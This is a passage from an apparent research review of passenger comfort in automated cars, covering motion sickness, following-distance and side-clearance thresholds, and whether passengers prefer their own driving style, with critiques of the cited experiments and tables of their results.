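| Longitudinal dose (m/s^1.5) | 4.7 | 13.1 |
| Lateral dose (m/s^1.5) | 7.0 | 12.8 |
| Vertical dose (m/s^1.5) | 6.3 | 6.6 |
| Vomiting predicted from the vertical dose | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| Average discomfort in the first minute | 1.40 | 1.25 |
| Average discomfort in the ninth minute | 1.62 | 2.92 |

The two rides had almost identical vertical motion, but scores on a sickness questionnaire rose significantly only after the assertive one. The students rated the assertive ride no less comfortable than the gentle one in the first minute, but less comfortable as time passed. A peak limit misses this gradual increase in discomfort. The students were unusually resistant to motion sickness, so typical passengers might have reacted more strongly.

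Asua, Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *Analysis of the Motion Sickness and the Lack of Comfort*. In drives over a 26 km route near Bilbao, longitudinal and lateral acceleration contributed much more to discomfort than vertical acceleration did. However, only four passengers gave their opinions.

Engineers adapting the formula to cars also need to know whether its frequency filter is right. For *Advancing ISO 2631-1 by considering pre-emesis symptoms in carsickness*, Bos, Souman and colleagues (2024) moved 96 people back and forth along one of three axes for up to 20 minutes at a time. Peak acceleration was always 2 m/s², but the frequency ranged from 0.06 to 3.2 Hz. People were most sensitive at 0.23 Hz, slightly above the standard's 0.17 Hz, and higher frequencies made them sicker than the standard predicts. This pattern varied little with the direction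 of motion, so a single filter may be enough for all three axes.

Cars produce a lot of slower motion, whose effect is less certain. In *Visually induced motion sickness correlates with on-road car sickness*, Irmak, de Winkel and Happee (2025) recorded ordinary drives in and around Delft. Longitudinal acceleration was strongest between 0.01 and 0.04 Hz (one cycle every 25 to 100 s), and lateral acceleration between 0.01 and 0.1 Hz.

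Donohew and Griffin concluded in 2004 that people are much more sensitive to such slow motion than the standard assumes, but Bos and colleagues found no such sensitivity. They point out that the earlier experiment used much weaker acceleration at its lowest frequencies (about 0.2 m/s²) than at 0.2 Hz (1.3 m/s²), and they consider their own constant 2 m/s² a better basis for a filter. Either way, an automated car should avoid small corrections every few seconds. If Donohew and Griffin are right, it should also smooth the long, gradual changes of speed between traffic lights.

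### Seeing the road

Most researchers think people get motion sick when the motion they sense differs from the motion their brain expects. Drivers know when they are about to turn or brake, which helps explain why they rarely get sick. Passengers are less able to predict these movements, especially if they can't see out.

Irmak, Pool and Happee (2020), in *Objective and subjective responses to motion sickness*, tested how seeing the road affected passengers' motion sickness in a Toyota Prius. Passengers sat in the middle of the back seat for up to half an hour while a driver weaved along a closed road at 25 km/h, completing a left-right cycle every 5 s. They could see the road in one session, and cardboard hid it in the other. Each minute they rated their symptoms on the Misery Scale (MISC), which runs from 0 (no symptoms) through 6 (mild nausea) to 10 (vomiting). The experimenters ended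 the drive for anyone who reached 7 (moderate nausea).

For the 18 people who took both rides, the average sickness score over the drive was 4.2 without a view and 2.3 with one. At the end, the averages were 5.3 and 3.3. Two thirds had to stop early when they couldn't see out, compared with one third when they could. The real difference in scores was probably larger, because the researchers counted everyone who stopped as a 7 for the rest of the half hour, although some would have become sicker.

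The rides were too extreme for the scores to apply to a normal trip. Sideways acceleration peaked at 0.4 g (3.9 m/s²), about four times the upper limit of "So-so" in the platform experiment. Three of the 18 participants were also experimenters and knew what the study was testing.

Irmak and colleagues think the view outside helped mainly by showing passengers what the car would do next. But the driver weaved in time with a metronome, so passengers whose view was blocked by cardboard could have learned the rhythm without seeing out. Anticipating each turn may therefore explain only part of the benefit.

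A view may also help less on a straight road. Irmak and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment in which Butler and Griffin moved people slowly forwards and backwards. It found no difference in sickness between people who could see out, people who could see only the cabin and people wearing blindfolds. In real traffic, though, a passenger can watch the brake lights ahead.

The same slalom drives exposed another weakness of the dose formula, which counts a minute of weaving the same whether it comes before or after a break. In a separate experiment, passengers without a view rested after the first drive until their score fell to 2, then set off again. Their scores rose by a median of 1.02 points a minute during the second drive, compared with 0.40 during the first. The formula accounts for neither the recovery during a rest nor the extra sensitivity that remains afterwards.

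### Reading and screens

Many people hope to read or work in an automated car, which takes their eyes off the road. Kotian, Pool and Happee (2025), in *Personalizing motion sickness models*, reanalysed an on-road experiment by Metzulat and colleagues in which 20 passengers rode a fixed route while doing different tasks. The average final MISC score was about 4.5 with a listening task, 5 with a static visual task and 6.5 with a dynamic visual one. Even the listening task left passengers with clear symptoms. Metzulat and colleagues ended a ride when the passenger's score reached 7, which probably narrowed the differences between tasks.

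An ordinary drive seems much milder. In the Delft study, 22 people sat in the back of a car and read short texts on a laptop for up to an hour. Half had an average score of 2.1 or less up to the end of the drive or the point where they first felt mild nausea. The study had no ride without reading, so it gives a rough idea of sickness on a commute but not of how much the laptop contributed.

Kotian and colleagues also used data from 24 people who took matching drives in a real car and a moving simulator. By the end, the average sickness score was about 5.5 in the car and 1.5 in the simulator. A driving style that passes a comfort test in a simulator could therefore make people sick on the road.

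### Warning passengers what comes next

If unexpected motion causes sickness, a warning should help a passenger who is looking at a screen. Kuiper and Bos tested this premise by moving people who could not see out back and forth on a sled. According to Irmak and colleagues, final sickness scores averaged 3.6 when the movements were unpredictable and 2.3 when they were predictable. In *Knowing what's coming*, Kuiper and colleagues then found that sounds announcing otherwise unpredictable movements could also reduce sickness.

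Visual warnings have produced some of the largest reductions in sickness. In an experiment by Karjanto and colleagues, described by Irmak and colleagues, passengers who couldn't see out were warned of left and right turns. They scored 1.4 on a sickness questionnaire, compared with 10.4 without the warnings.

Feenstra and colleagues had earlier found that information about coming movements in a simulated turbulent flight lowered the average final MISC score from 2 to 0.5. Irmak and colleagues caution that these effects may look so large partly because of the motion or sickness scale each experiment used.

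Vibrations have been less successful. In *The (in)effectiveness of anticipatory vibrotactile cues in mitigating motion sickness*, participants felt a vibration 0.33, 1 or 3 s before a sled moved forward. None of these warnings reduced sickness significantly more than a vibration that came after the movement had begun. The 3 s warning may have confused people, because movements could be only 4 s apart, and about a quarter of participants thought the vibrations came both before and during the movements. That doesn't explain why the shorter warnings failed. Car makers can't assume that a signal will work just because it comes early enough.

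### How much people differ

Estimates of how many people get carsick depend on the question asked. *Beyond Seasickness* estimates that 60 to 70% of passengers suffer from it at some point. In a survey of 4,479 people in five countries, cited in *Investigating the impact of different road scenarios on the induction intensity*, 46% had experienced motion sickness in the previous five years. Sivak and Schoettle, cited in *Vestibular time constant and individual susceptibility to motion sickness in real-world driving*, expected 6 to 10% of American adults in fully automated vehicles to feel some motion sickness often, usually or always. All three figures could be right, but designing for only the 6 to 10% would fail many more passengers than designing for the 60 to 70%.

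People differ widely even on the same ride. In the slalom, some passengers never felt sick, some developed symptoms that levelled off, and others got worse faster and faster until they had to stop. One passenger had no symptoms with a view but deteriorated rapidly without it. An average score does not show these differences, and a dose limit based on it would not account for them.

A person's reaction varies less from session to session than reactions vary between people. Irmak and colleagues put 13 people through the slalom without a view in three sessions about a week apart. They fitted a model with two adjustable values to each person's scores in the second session, then used it to predict the third. The average error was 23%, compared with 47% when they used another participant's values.

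That comparison makes the personal model look somewhat better than it is, because another person picked at random is a poor guide. A model of the average passenger would be harder to beat. Kotian and colleagues found that individual models fitted people's scores 1.7 times better than an average model did, but this measured fit to past rides, not prediction of new ones. The retest also covered only a few weeks, and the participants were less prone to sickness than average. Still, reactions seem stable enough to justify work on controllers that take a passenger's tolerance into account. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries this with simulated passengers.

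It is harder to identify susceptible passengers without first making them ill. The usual tool is a questionnaire about past sickness in cars, boats and other transport. In the Delft study, its scores correlated at 0.60 with symptoms after the drive, which accounts for about 35% of the differences in symptoms between people. An earlier study of car passengers found a correlation of only 0.21.

Irmak and colleagues also tried to predict carsickness by showing participants ten minutes of sickening images in a virtual reality headset. Reactions to the headset had a correlation of 0.51 with symptoms after the car ride, so the test did no better than the questionnaire, and it was much less pleasant. Together, the two measures accounted for 45% of the differences in symptoms, but the headset's contribution was not statistically significant.

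Age and sex only roughly predict how susceptible a person is to motion sickness. According to *Beyond Seasickness*, women report more motion sickness than men on average, and susceptibility peaks before puberty and then declines. Genes may matter more than age or sex. Irmak and colleagues cite a study of adult female twins in which genetic factors explained about half of the variation in susceptibility.

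## Experiments on following distance and side clearance

Hard braking, sharp cornering and motion sickness all involve forces on the passenger's body. Passengers can also feel uneasy in a car that moves smoothly if it is too close to the car ahead or to something beside it.

In *User comfort and naturalness of automated driving*, Peng, Wei and colleagues explain this unease with an idea from the traffic psychologist Heikki Summala: people feel safe and comfortable as long as they have a safety margin, meaning enough distance, in space and time, between the vehicle and the objects around it. When one car follows another, the time gap is a natural measure of this margin. If both cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the one behind avoids a collision only if it starts braking within one time gap of the one in front. An automated car may react faster than a person, but passengers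 probably still judge the gap by what a human driver would need.

Summala and Näätänen argued that drivers normally feel no risk and notice it only when a margin becomes too small. Wilde argued that drivers always aim for some level of risk above zero. If Summala and Näätänen are right, discomfort should stay low over a wide range of gaps and then rise quickly, which would make a threshold fairly easy to find.

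### Where discomfort begins

*The influence of time headway on subjective driver states* (Siebert, Oehl and Pfister, 2014) describes how Lewis-Evans, de Waard and Brookhuis (2010) tested this idea. Both teams use the term "time headway", but Siebert and colleagues define it as the time gap.

Lewis-Evans and colleagues had 40 people steer a simulated car along a city street at 50 km/h. The simulator held the car at one of eight gaps, from 0.5 to 4.0 s, behind another vehicle for about three minutes at a time. Ratings of risk, difficulty, effort and comfort hardly changed between 4.0 and 2.0 s but worsened at shorter gaps.

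Siebert and colleagues repeated the experiment with 33 students at 50, 100 and 150 km/h and found the same pattern at each speed. The students also rated how critical each gap was. Their average rating was "harmless" for gaps of 2.0 s or more, "unpleasant" for 1.0 s and "dangerous" for 0.5 s. A gap of 1.5 s was rated "unpleasant" at 50 km/h but "harmless" at the higher speeds.

The size of the gap explained 39 to 52% of the variation in comfort ratings between 2.0 and 0.5 s, depending on speed, but at most 2% between 4.0 and 2.5 s. Because the tested gaps were half a second apart, the start of the rise in discomfort can be placed only roughly, between 2.0 and 1.5 s. The pattern didn't hold for everyone. Even at 4.0 s, 9 to 15 of the 33 students reported some risk, depending on speed.

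In *The exact determination of subjective risk and comfort thresholds in car following*, Siebert, Oehl and colleagues (2017) tried to find each person's threshold more precisely. They changed the gap to the car ahead while 38 participants watched it, first in steps of half a second and then in steps of a tenth of a second. One group said "now" when the distance started or stopped being comfortable, and the other when it started or stopped feeling risky.

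| Average threshold | 50 km/h | 100 km/h | 150 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort (20 people) | 1.71 s (24 m) | 1.65 s (46 m) | 1.71 s (71 m) |
| Risk (18 people) | 1.91 s (26 m) | 1.93 s (54 m) | 1.82 s (76 m) |

The thresholds in metres roughly tripled as the speed tripled, so people seemed to judge the gap in seconds. People who wanted a long gap at one speed usually wanted one at the others too, with correlations of at least 0.79. But individuals differed a lot, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 s in the comfort group. If the thresholds follow a bell curve, a gap of 1.7 s would satisfy only half the group, and it would take 2.4 s to satisfy about five in six.

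Siebert and colleagues had expected people to stop feeling comfortable before they began to feel at risk, which would make the comfort thresholds longer than the risk thresholds. The comfort thresholds were slightly shorter, but the difference was not significant. One possible reason is that waiting for a feeling of risk to start is a different task from waiting for comfort to end.

The direction of change also mattered. People objected to a shrinking gap at distances they accepted when the gap was growing. TNO's *Behavioural aspects of automatic vehicle guidance*, a 1996 report from a Dutch research institute, found an even larger effect of the starting point. People in a simulator adjusted the headway of an automated car until it felt comfortable, settling on an average of 0.70 s when it started very short and 1.46 s when it started long. Passengers who set their own gap could therefore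 choose very different ones depending on the car's default setting.

### Speed, fog and large vehicles

In *How speed and visibility influence preferred headway distances in highly automated driving* (Siebert and Wallis, 2019), 35 students had no control over the car, whereas participants in both of Siebert's other experiments steered. The students experienced each following gap for 10 s and rated it by moving a lever between "uncomfortable" (0%) and "comfortable" (100%). The table lists the shortest gap at which the median rating was above 50%.

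| Speed | Clear view | Light fog | Behind a truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 1.5 s (21 m) | 2.5 s (35 m) | 2.5 s (35 m) |
| 100 km/h | 1.25 s (35 m) | 1.75 s (49 m) | 1.75 s (49 m) |
| 150 km/h | 1.0 s (42 m) | 1.25 s (52 m) | 1.5 s (63 m) |

This time, the acceptable gap in seconds became shorter as speed increased. The lack of control may have contributed, but Siebert and Wallis point out that simply disliking it should affect all speeds equally. The students in the 2014 experiment, who did steer, had also judged a 1.5 s gap more harshly at 50 km/h than at higher speeds. Alternatively, people may judge partly in metres and find 20 m close at any speed. A gap of 10 m plus the distance travelled in 0.8 s would be within 3 m of all three clear-view values.

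Small differences in the ratings could change the exact values in the table. With a clear view at 50 km/h, the median rating was between 51 and 52.2% for every gap from 1.5 to 2.0 s, which is practically neutral. In fog at the same speed, the 2.0 s gap missed the cut-off by 0.1 percentage points. A spring also pulled the lever towards the middle, which may have kept mild opinions close to 50%.

Comfort kept improving well beyond these gaps. At 150 km/h with a clear view, the median rating rose from 67% at 2.0 s to 97% at 4.0 s. In the 2014 experiment, ratings levelled off beyond 2 s, but they were already near the end of the scale and had little room to improve. The shortest gap that avoids discomfort may therefore be shorter than the gap passengers prefer.

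Fog may affect drivers and passengers differently. The students in the automated car wanted more distance in fog, but Saffarian, Happee and de Winter (2012) start *Why do drivers maintain short headways in fog* from the observation that drivers tend to follow closely. Results from other driving studies conflict on whether fog shortens or lengthens the gap. In one experiment that Siebert and Wallis cite, with visibility of 41 m, some drivers stayed close enough to see the car ahead, while others dropped back until they lost sight of it.

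Passengers in fog may not want to lose sight of the car ahead. In the automated car, visibility in fog was 200 m. At 150 km/h, a gap of 4.0 s put the car ahead 167 m away, near the limit of what the students could see, and their median rating was 62%, compared with 97% in clear weather. So in fog, a gap could be too long as well as too short. The truck results are harder to interpret, because a truck is bigger than a car and also blocks the view.

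In all three experiments, the two vehicles travelled at the same speed whenever the simulator held the gap constant. In traffic, how quickly the gap is closing also matters. A car travelling at 50 km/h, 20 m behind another, has a time gap of 1.4 s whatever the speed of the car ahead. At constant speeds, it would hit a car moving at 40 km/h in 7.2 s and a stopped car in 1.4 s. Peng and colleagues cite work by He and colleagues on partly automated cars, in which both the distance and the time to collision affected how risky merging and braking vehicles seemed. A car that only kept its time gap above a comfort threshold could still frighten passengers by approaching a queue too fast.

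### Trucks a few metres apart

Automated trucks could save fuel by driving close together. In *Biosignal Analysis to Assess Mental Stress in Automatic Driving of Trucks*, Zheng, Yamabe and colleagues (2015) cite reductions in air resistance of about 8% at a gap of 12 m, 12% at 8 m and 17% at 4 m. They tested how ten men felt at these distances in a moving simulator at 80 km/h. Each drive lasted 5 to 8 minutes, and participants rated their comfort afterwards from 1 (discomfort) to 5 (comfort). The researchers also calculated stress scores from sensor recordings of palm sweating and activity in a jaw muscle.

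| Gap | Time gap | Who drove | Mean comfort | Stress score, palm | Stress score, jaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 25 m | 1.1 s | Participant | 3.8 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 12 m | 0.54 s | Automated system | 2.8 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| 8 m | 0.36 s | Automated system | 1.9 | 1.21 | 1.51 |
| 4 m | 0.18 s | Automated system | 1.3 | 2.26 | 2.29 |

The drop from 3.8 to 2.8 may not be due to distance alone, because the participants drove themselves at 25 m and were passengers at 12 m. The manual drive also always came first. A ride in the automated truck at 25 m would have separated the effect of distance from the effect of being a passenger. The drop from 2.8 to 1.3 is better evidence for an effect of distance, since the automated system drove at all three distances and their order was random.

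Even there, participants were rating more than steady following. At an unpredictable moment in each drive, the truck ahead slowed from 80 to 30 km/h, and the automated truck braked with it. The average palm stress score was 0.73 during steady driving and 1.79 during this event. Someone who gave the 4 m drive the lowest rating may have been thinking mainly of the braking.

The shortest acceptable gap also depends on the level of comfort designers aim to match. TNO recommended a headway of at least 0.86 s for automated cars to match the comfort of ordinary rush-hour traffic, or 0.29 s to match that of traffic incidents. Commuters put up with rush hour because they have to get to work, so matching it is a modest goal. Automated lane-keeping systems covered by UN Regulation No. 157 would still have to keep its minimum time gaps, even if passengers accepted shorter ones.

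Passengers in the first vehicle of a closely spaced group have the short gap behind them. In a simulator experiment described in the US Federal Highway Administration's *The Driver's Response to Decreasing Vehicle Separations During Transitions* (1996), drivers were on average relatively comfortable in that position. They may worry less about a vehicle they don't have to look at.

### Driving and being driven

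The gap people choose as drivers depends heavily on the instructions. Lewis-Evans and colleagues asked participants to follow as closely as they comfortably could, and the average gap was 1.78 s. Siebert and colleagues asked for the distance people would keep in real life and got averages of about 3 s at 50 and 100 km/h and 4 s at 150 km/h. Comparing a passenger's threshold with Siebert's figures would suggest that people accept much shorter gaps when a car drives them, but the difference may come mostly from the instructions.

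The 2017 experiment allows a fairer comparison because the same people reported their thresholds both ways. In the comfort group, average thresholds were 1.80 to 1.98 s when participants controlled the speed and 1.65 to 1.71 s when the simulator did. Across both groups, the difference between the two conditions narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants always did the simulator-controlled part first. In the comfort group, the two thresholds correlated at 0.75 to 0.91. Siebert and colleagues conclude that a person's own driving can indicate what gap they would want from an automated car.

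That conclusion is reasonable as a starting point for people who still steer. It is less certain for passengers with no controls, because the lever experiment did not test people while they drove. The TNO results offer some support, because the headways people chose in the automated car matched those in normal traffic. So far there is little evidence that passengers need much longer gaps than they keep as drivers.

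The thresholds may be too long for real roads. Siebert and colleagues cite evidence that the same distance seems more critical in a simulator than in a real car, and that drivers follow more closely in real traffic. Most of their participants were students in their early twenties.

### Getting used to short gaps

In these experiments, people spent between ten seconds and a few minutes at each distance. A commuter would spend hours, and might come to accept gaps that seemed alarming on the first day. Siebert and colleagues cite a road study by Pereira and colleagues in which drivers' preferred distances changed as they used adaptive cruise control, a system that keeps a set gap to the car ahead. This finding suggests that a threshold measured on a first ride may change, so a car should measure it again later.

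Exposure to short gaps can also affect how people drive themselves. Skottke and colleagues found that riding in an automated convoy changed the distance people kept when they drove afterwards. Gouy and colleagues found that driving beside closely spaced vehicles could temporarily change drivers' preferred gaps. This matters for safety because a driver who takes over from the automated system and keeps its short gap cannot react as fast as the system.

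In the TNO experiment, people chose higher speeds after riding in the automated car. The experiment had no comparison group that drove manually throughout, so the participants may only have become used to the simulator. None of these results shows whether a passenger's discomfort at a gap of, say, half a second fades with practice or the passenger just stops complaining.

### Room at the sides

There is much less evidence on side clearance. Peng and colleagues studied it with 24 people in a moving simulator at the University of Leeds. The simulated car drove itself along a copy of a real British road, about six miles long, with parked cars, hedges, fences and buildings. Participants experienced three driving styles and rated their comfort from −5 to +5 on 24 stretches of road. The researchers took the largest value of each motion or distance measure on each stretch, then estimated how much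 the rating changed when that value rose by one standard deviation.

| Measure | Change in comfort rating |
|---|---|
| Sideways acceleration | −0.93 |
| Yaw acceleration (how abruptly the car's turning speeds up or slows down) | −0.57 |
| Yaw rate (how fast the car turns) | +0.37 |
| Longitudinal jerk | +0.34 |
| Yaw (how far the car turns) | +0.19 |
| Distance from the centre of the road | −0.07, not significant |

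Passengers clearly disliked strong sideways acceleration, but the car's position on the road made no detectable difference. They may still have minded passing close to a parked car. Distance from the centre of the road is a poor measure of clearance, because the same distance can leave plenty of room on a wide road and very little on a narrow one. The researchers also used the largest distance from the centre, which would miss a moment when the car drifted towards the opposite lane.

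Peng and colleagues suggest that the result for yaw was positive because passengers like the car to cut corners, as human drivers do. Cutting a corner makes the bend gentler but takes the car closer to the edge of its lane. Passengers might like this less with a truck coming the other way, but the simulated route had no other moving traffic. The researchers acknowledge that the situations may not have been critical enough for distance to matter.

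The experiment therefore can't provide a comfortable clearance in metres for oncoming vehicles, cyclists or walls. Research on drivers overtaking cyclists has looked mainly at how much room the drivers leave. Those distances would be a sensible first setting for an automated car, but a front-seat passenger usually sits on the side nearer the cyclist and may want more room than the driver would leave.

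## Do passengers want a car that drives as they do?

In the car-following experiments, people who wanted a long gap as drivers also tended to want one when the simulator controlled the speed. Many researchers have assumed that the same is true of driving style as a whole, so that a brisk driver would want a brisk automated car. This is plausible because passengers should be able to predict when a car that drives as they do will brake and how it will take a bend.

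Passengers may well not want a car that drives as they do, because drivers choose each movement and can change it at once, while passengers have to put up with whatever the car does. Horswill and McKenna reported in 1999 that people preferred lower speeds when they were not in control.

To test whether passengers prefer their own driving style, researchers record a person driving a set route and later replay the recording as an automated ride, preferably without revealing whose driving it is. The same person also rides in other styles and rates every ride. If people want their own style, the replay should get the best ratings.

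### Mistaking a preferred style for one's own

Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested this with 15 students. They sat at a table with a steering wheel and pedals, facing a projection screen, and felt no motion. The students first drove a 9.6-mile track. On a later date, they rode through four traffic situations in four driving styles: their own, another participant's, a defensive one and an aggressive one.

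In a pilot, some people recognised their own driving from its mistakes, such as stopping too early because the brake was stiff. So for the main experiment, the researchers changed the scenery, shuffled the order of the situations and smoothed out some of the weaving. They also gave every drive a defensiveness score, which combined measures such as the distance to the car ahead, the braking distance before a junction and the speed in turns. Thirteen of the 15 participants scored between the aggressive and the defensive car.

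Nine participants preferred a style other than their own in at least one situation. On average, the preferred styles were more defensive than the participants' own (p = 0.012). The test treated about 60 choices as independent, although they came from only 15 people, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

The difference was also significant in only two of the four situations: overtaking a slow car while another approached quickly in the next lane, and stopping at traffic lights before turning left. In a different lane-change situation, people's average choice was more aggressive than their own driving, because several had left even more room than the defensive car did. One participant complained that a replay of their own drive "gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

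Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car that drives the way they think they drive. Depending on the situation, 80 to 93% of participants preferred the ride they thought was most like their own driving, but 46 to 67% failed to identify which ride was theirs. The defensiveness of the style they preferred correlated at 0.86 with the defensiveness of the style they thought was their own, but the latter correlated at only 0.40 with the defensiveness of their actual style.

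The influence could also run the other way, from preference to perceived similarity. Participants rated their preference and the similarity to their own driving in the same interview, after the rides. Someone who has just enjoyed a ride may say "that's how I drive" because they think of themselves as a good driver. In that case, their self-image can't be used to predict their preference. Before the experiment, most participants had placed themselves midway between conservative and adventurous, and only one had called himself conservative, which makes it less likely that they chose defensive rides to match an existing self-image.

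### Better than which alternative?

A preference for one's own driving style is hard to interpret without knowing which other styles were compared. In *Supporting Older Drivers Through Emerging In-Vehicle Technologies*, Hartwich (2017) had 20 people aged 25 to 35 and 20 aged 65 to 84 drive 7.5 km of rural road and motorway in a stationary simulator. About six weeks later, each person rode through recordings of their own drive and those of two other participants, in random order.

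The younger group found their own style more comfortable, and the older group preferred the unfamiliar styles. The two groups' preferences differed significantly (p = 0.008) and cancelled each other out in the overall average. Enjoyment, acceptance and the discomfort that passengers reported with a handset during the ride followed the same pattern.

Hartwich's explanation is that older people drive slowly to compensate for declining senses and reactions, and don't want a machine to do the same. The older participants enjoyed a ride more when it was faster than their own driving (a rank correlation of 0.33), though everyone interviewed wanted the car to respect speed limits. But the older participants' comfort ratings were not significantly related to speed, so the explanation fits enjoyment better than comfort.

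The choice of recordings may also have influenced the results. Hartwich took the unfamiliar rides from a pool of 16 drives that contained no speeding, unnecessarily slow driving or missed exits. She replaced participants' own recordings only if they showed a missed exit. An older participant who had driven very slowly on the motorway therefore had to compare that drive with others chosen partly because they contained no unnecessarily slow driving.

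This selection can't explain why the younger group preferred their own driving, since their recordings had the same disadvantage. But they had already ridden through their own recording once, in the first session, and may have liked knowing what came next. They also weren't offered a deliberately gentle automated style, which they might have preferred to both their own driving and a stranger's.

*Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues, 2024) included a gentle style of this kind. The researchers secretly recorded people in a moving simulator on a 5 km copy of a German rural road. Eight of the 40 participants dropped out with motion sickness, leaving 25 men and 7 women with an average age of 29. Each rode in four styles, once in clear weather and once in rain. The settings for the three artificial styles came from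 an earlier study of people driving on real rural roads.

| Ride | Mean comfort rating (out of 10) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Passive: gentle cornering, moves away from oncoming traffic | 8.40 | 1.41 |
| Lane centre: keeps to the middle of the lane | 7.92 | 1.62 |
| Replay of the participant's own drive | 7.06 | 2.46 |
| Sporty: faster cornering, cuts bends | 5.80 | 2.40 |

Participants found the passive car significantly more comfortable than the replay of their own driving. Their ratings of the replays varied more, as expected, because each person rated a different recording. Only 18% of participants clearly recognised the replay as their own drive, and 23% saw no similarity.

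The replay copied only each participant's steering, though, because a computer had controlled the speed during the recorded drives. Half of the participants had never used a driving simulator, so their steering may have been less steady than on a real road. The result is good evidence that people prefer smooth automated steering to a copy of their own, but weaker evidence about speed or braking.

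Even the passive car could corner at up to 3.9 m/s², about twice the level at which sideways pushes became "Terrible" in the moving-platform experiment. A simulator can't fully reproduce the force of a long bend, which probably made such cornering easier to like.

On a real motorway, similarity between the car's driving and the passenger's own seemed to help. In *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics* (Vasile, Seitz and colleagues, 2023), 42 Mercedes-Benz employees first drove a 71 km route near Stuttgart. The researchers scored their driving from about 0 (very defensive) to 1 (very aggressive), using top speed, time gaps and time spent above the speed limit. The employees then rode the same route as passengers in a car presented as highly automated, while a safety driver supervised it and sometimes intervened.

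That car drove defensively, with an average score of 0.18. The 23 people whose own driving style was similar gave it a mean comfort rating of 2.26 on a scale from −3 to +3, compared with 1.83 from the 19 people who normally drove more aggressively. Safety ratings showed no relationship with the difference between the passenger's style and the car's.

The comfort ratings show only that defensive drivers liked a defensive car somewhat more than other drivers did. Vasile and colleagues take this as support for using a person's own driving style in the design, but the car offered only one style, so neither the defensive drivers nor the more aggressive ones experienced an aggressive car. The other drivers may have wanted a faster ride, or they may be harder to please, though they too found the car comfortable on the whole.

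### Natural but uncomfortable

A driving style can feel like one's own without being pleasant to ride in. In *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles*, Peng, Merat and colleagues asked 24 people in the Leeds moving simulator to rate the comfort of driving styles on one day and their naturalness on another. They defined natural driving as "closest to your own driving", so the naturalness ratings measured perceived similarity. Participants did not ride in replays of their own drives.

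Two of the styles were recordings of human drivers, one defensive and one aggressive. The third came from a neural network trained on ten people's driving. For each pair of styles, the researchers calculated an odds ratio. A value of 4 means the odds of a higher rating were four times as great for the style named first.

| Comparison | Odds ratio for comfort | Odds ratio for naturalness |
|---|---|---|
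| Defensive against machine-like | 7.2 | 5.0 |
| Defensive against aggressive | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Aggressive against machine-like | 1.8 | 2.6 |

Participants favoured the defensive style over the aggressive one much more strongly for comfort than for naturalness. This difference was clearest among the 11 participants who scored highest for sensation seeking, a personality trait linked to risk-taking. They found the two human styles about equally natural (odds ratio 1.5, not statistically significant) but still strongly favoured the defensive style for comfort (odds ratio 4.5). A car that copied a thrill-seeking driver could therefore feel natural to that driver and still be uncomfortable.

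The 13 people with lower scores found the defensive style more natural than the aggressive one, with an odds ratio of 2.6. Peng and colleagues present this as a personality difference, but with groups this small, chance could easily produce a gap between 1.5 and 2.6. The finding that people preferred defensive driving for comfort is much better supported, since it appeared in both groups.

Passengers do not necessarily dislike machine-like driving. The neural network's speed fluctuated more than the defensive driver's, and the researchers acknowledge that the network had little training data and a simple, manually tuned controller. In the German simulator, the car that kept to the middle of its lane drove in a very machine-like way and still came second for comfort.

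### What people say they want and what they choose

Surveys avoid the problems of simulators but rely on people to imagine the ride. Craig and Nojoumian, in *Should Self-Driving Cars Mimic Human Driving Behaviors?*, asked 352 people how they drove and then how they would want a self-driving car to drive. Cautious answers scored 0, moderate answers 0.5 and aggressive answers 1. The average was 0.48 for people's own driving and 0.38 for the car.

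Men wanted a car that drove slightly more gently than they did (0.44 compared with 0.50), and women wanted a larger difference (0.34 compared with 0.47). Among people who said they trusted self-driving cars, the difference between the two scores was not significant. Craig and Nojoumian conclude that these people want a car that drives as they do. They may be right, but a non-significant difference in part of the sample is weak evidence for this.

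Supporters of similarity have overstated the survey's findings. Galoustian (2021), in *Do Passengers Want Self-driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?*, a university news article about the survey, quotes the engineering dean as saying that comfort is likely to improve as automated driving gets closer to manual driving. The survey paper quotes the same sentence from a 2015 article by Butakov and Ioannou, who had collected data from a single 27-year-old driver. The survey did not find this; most people in it wanted something gentler than their own driving.

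In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Shah, Weber and Luedtke, 2026), fourteen participants drove on a highway in a moving simulator. They then rode in an automated car and adjusted its driving through a dashboard display until they found it comfortable and acceptable. With the settings they chose, the car drove more slowly than they had, changed its acceleration less abruptly, kept closer to the middle of the lane and stayed farther behind other vehicles.

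Participants did not choose all of these differences. They could change the car's following distance and the strength of its acceleration, for example, but not its lane position. The car probably stayed near the middle of the lane because its steering software kept it there. Some of the smoothness may also come from the software, since a computer doesn't make the small pedal corrections that people do.

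Shah and colleagues go further and describe the automated preferences as often "inversely related" to manual driving, which suggests that the most aggressive drivers chose the gentlest cars. They base this on a measure of similarity that was negative for most participants. If they standardised the manual and automated drives together, a general shift towards gentler driving would produce negative values by itself, even if aggressive drivers still chose brisker settings than cautious drivers did.

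The larger distances are compatible with the earlier car-following experiment, in which people accepted slightly shorter gaps when the simulator controlled the speed. That experiment measured the shortest gap people found comfortable, while Shah and colleagues measured the average distance over a whole drive. A slower car that overtakes less will often be farther from the traffic ahead, even if its passenger would accept a shorter gap.

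### The same passenger in rain or traffic

Preferences also vary with the situation, so a single style setting may not suit a passenger for a whole trip. In the experiment by Basu and colleagues, the difference between people's own and preferred styles changed significantly from one traffic situation to another. In *Investigating Users' Preferences in Adaptive Driving Styles for Level 2 Driving Automation*, Sajedinia, Akash and colleagues (2022) used a simulator to study Level 2 cars, which steer and control their own speed but need a driver to supervise them. They found that the preferred style depended on both the scenario and trust.

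Haselberger and colleagues found that rain lowered the sporty car's comfort rating from 6.25 to 5.34. Oncoming lorries made people less relaxed in every car except the passive one, which moved about 22 cm away from the middle of its lane as a lorry passed. Few participants knew why, as only 15% noticed clear differences in how the cars reacted to oncoming traffic.

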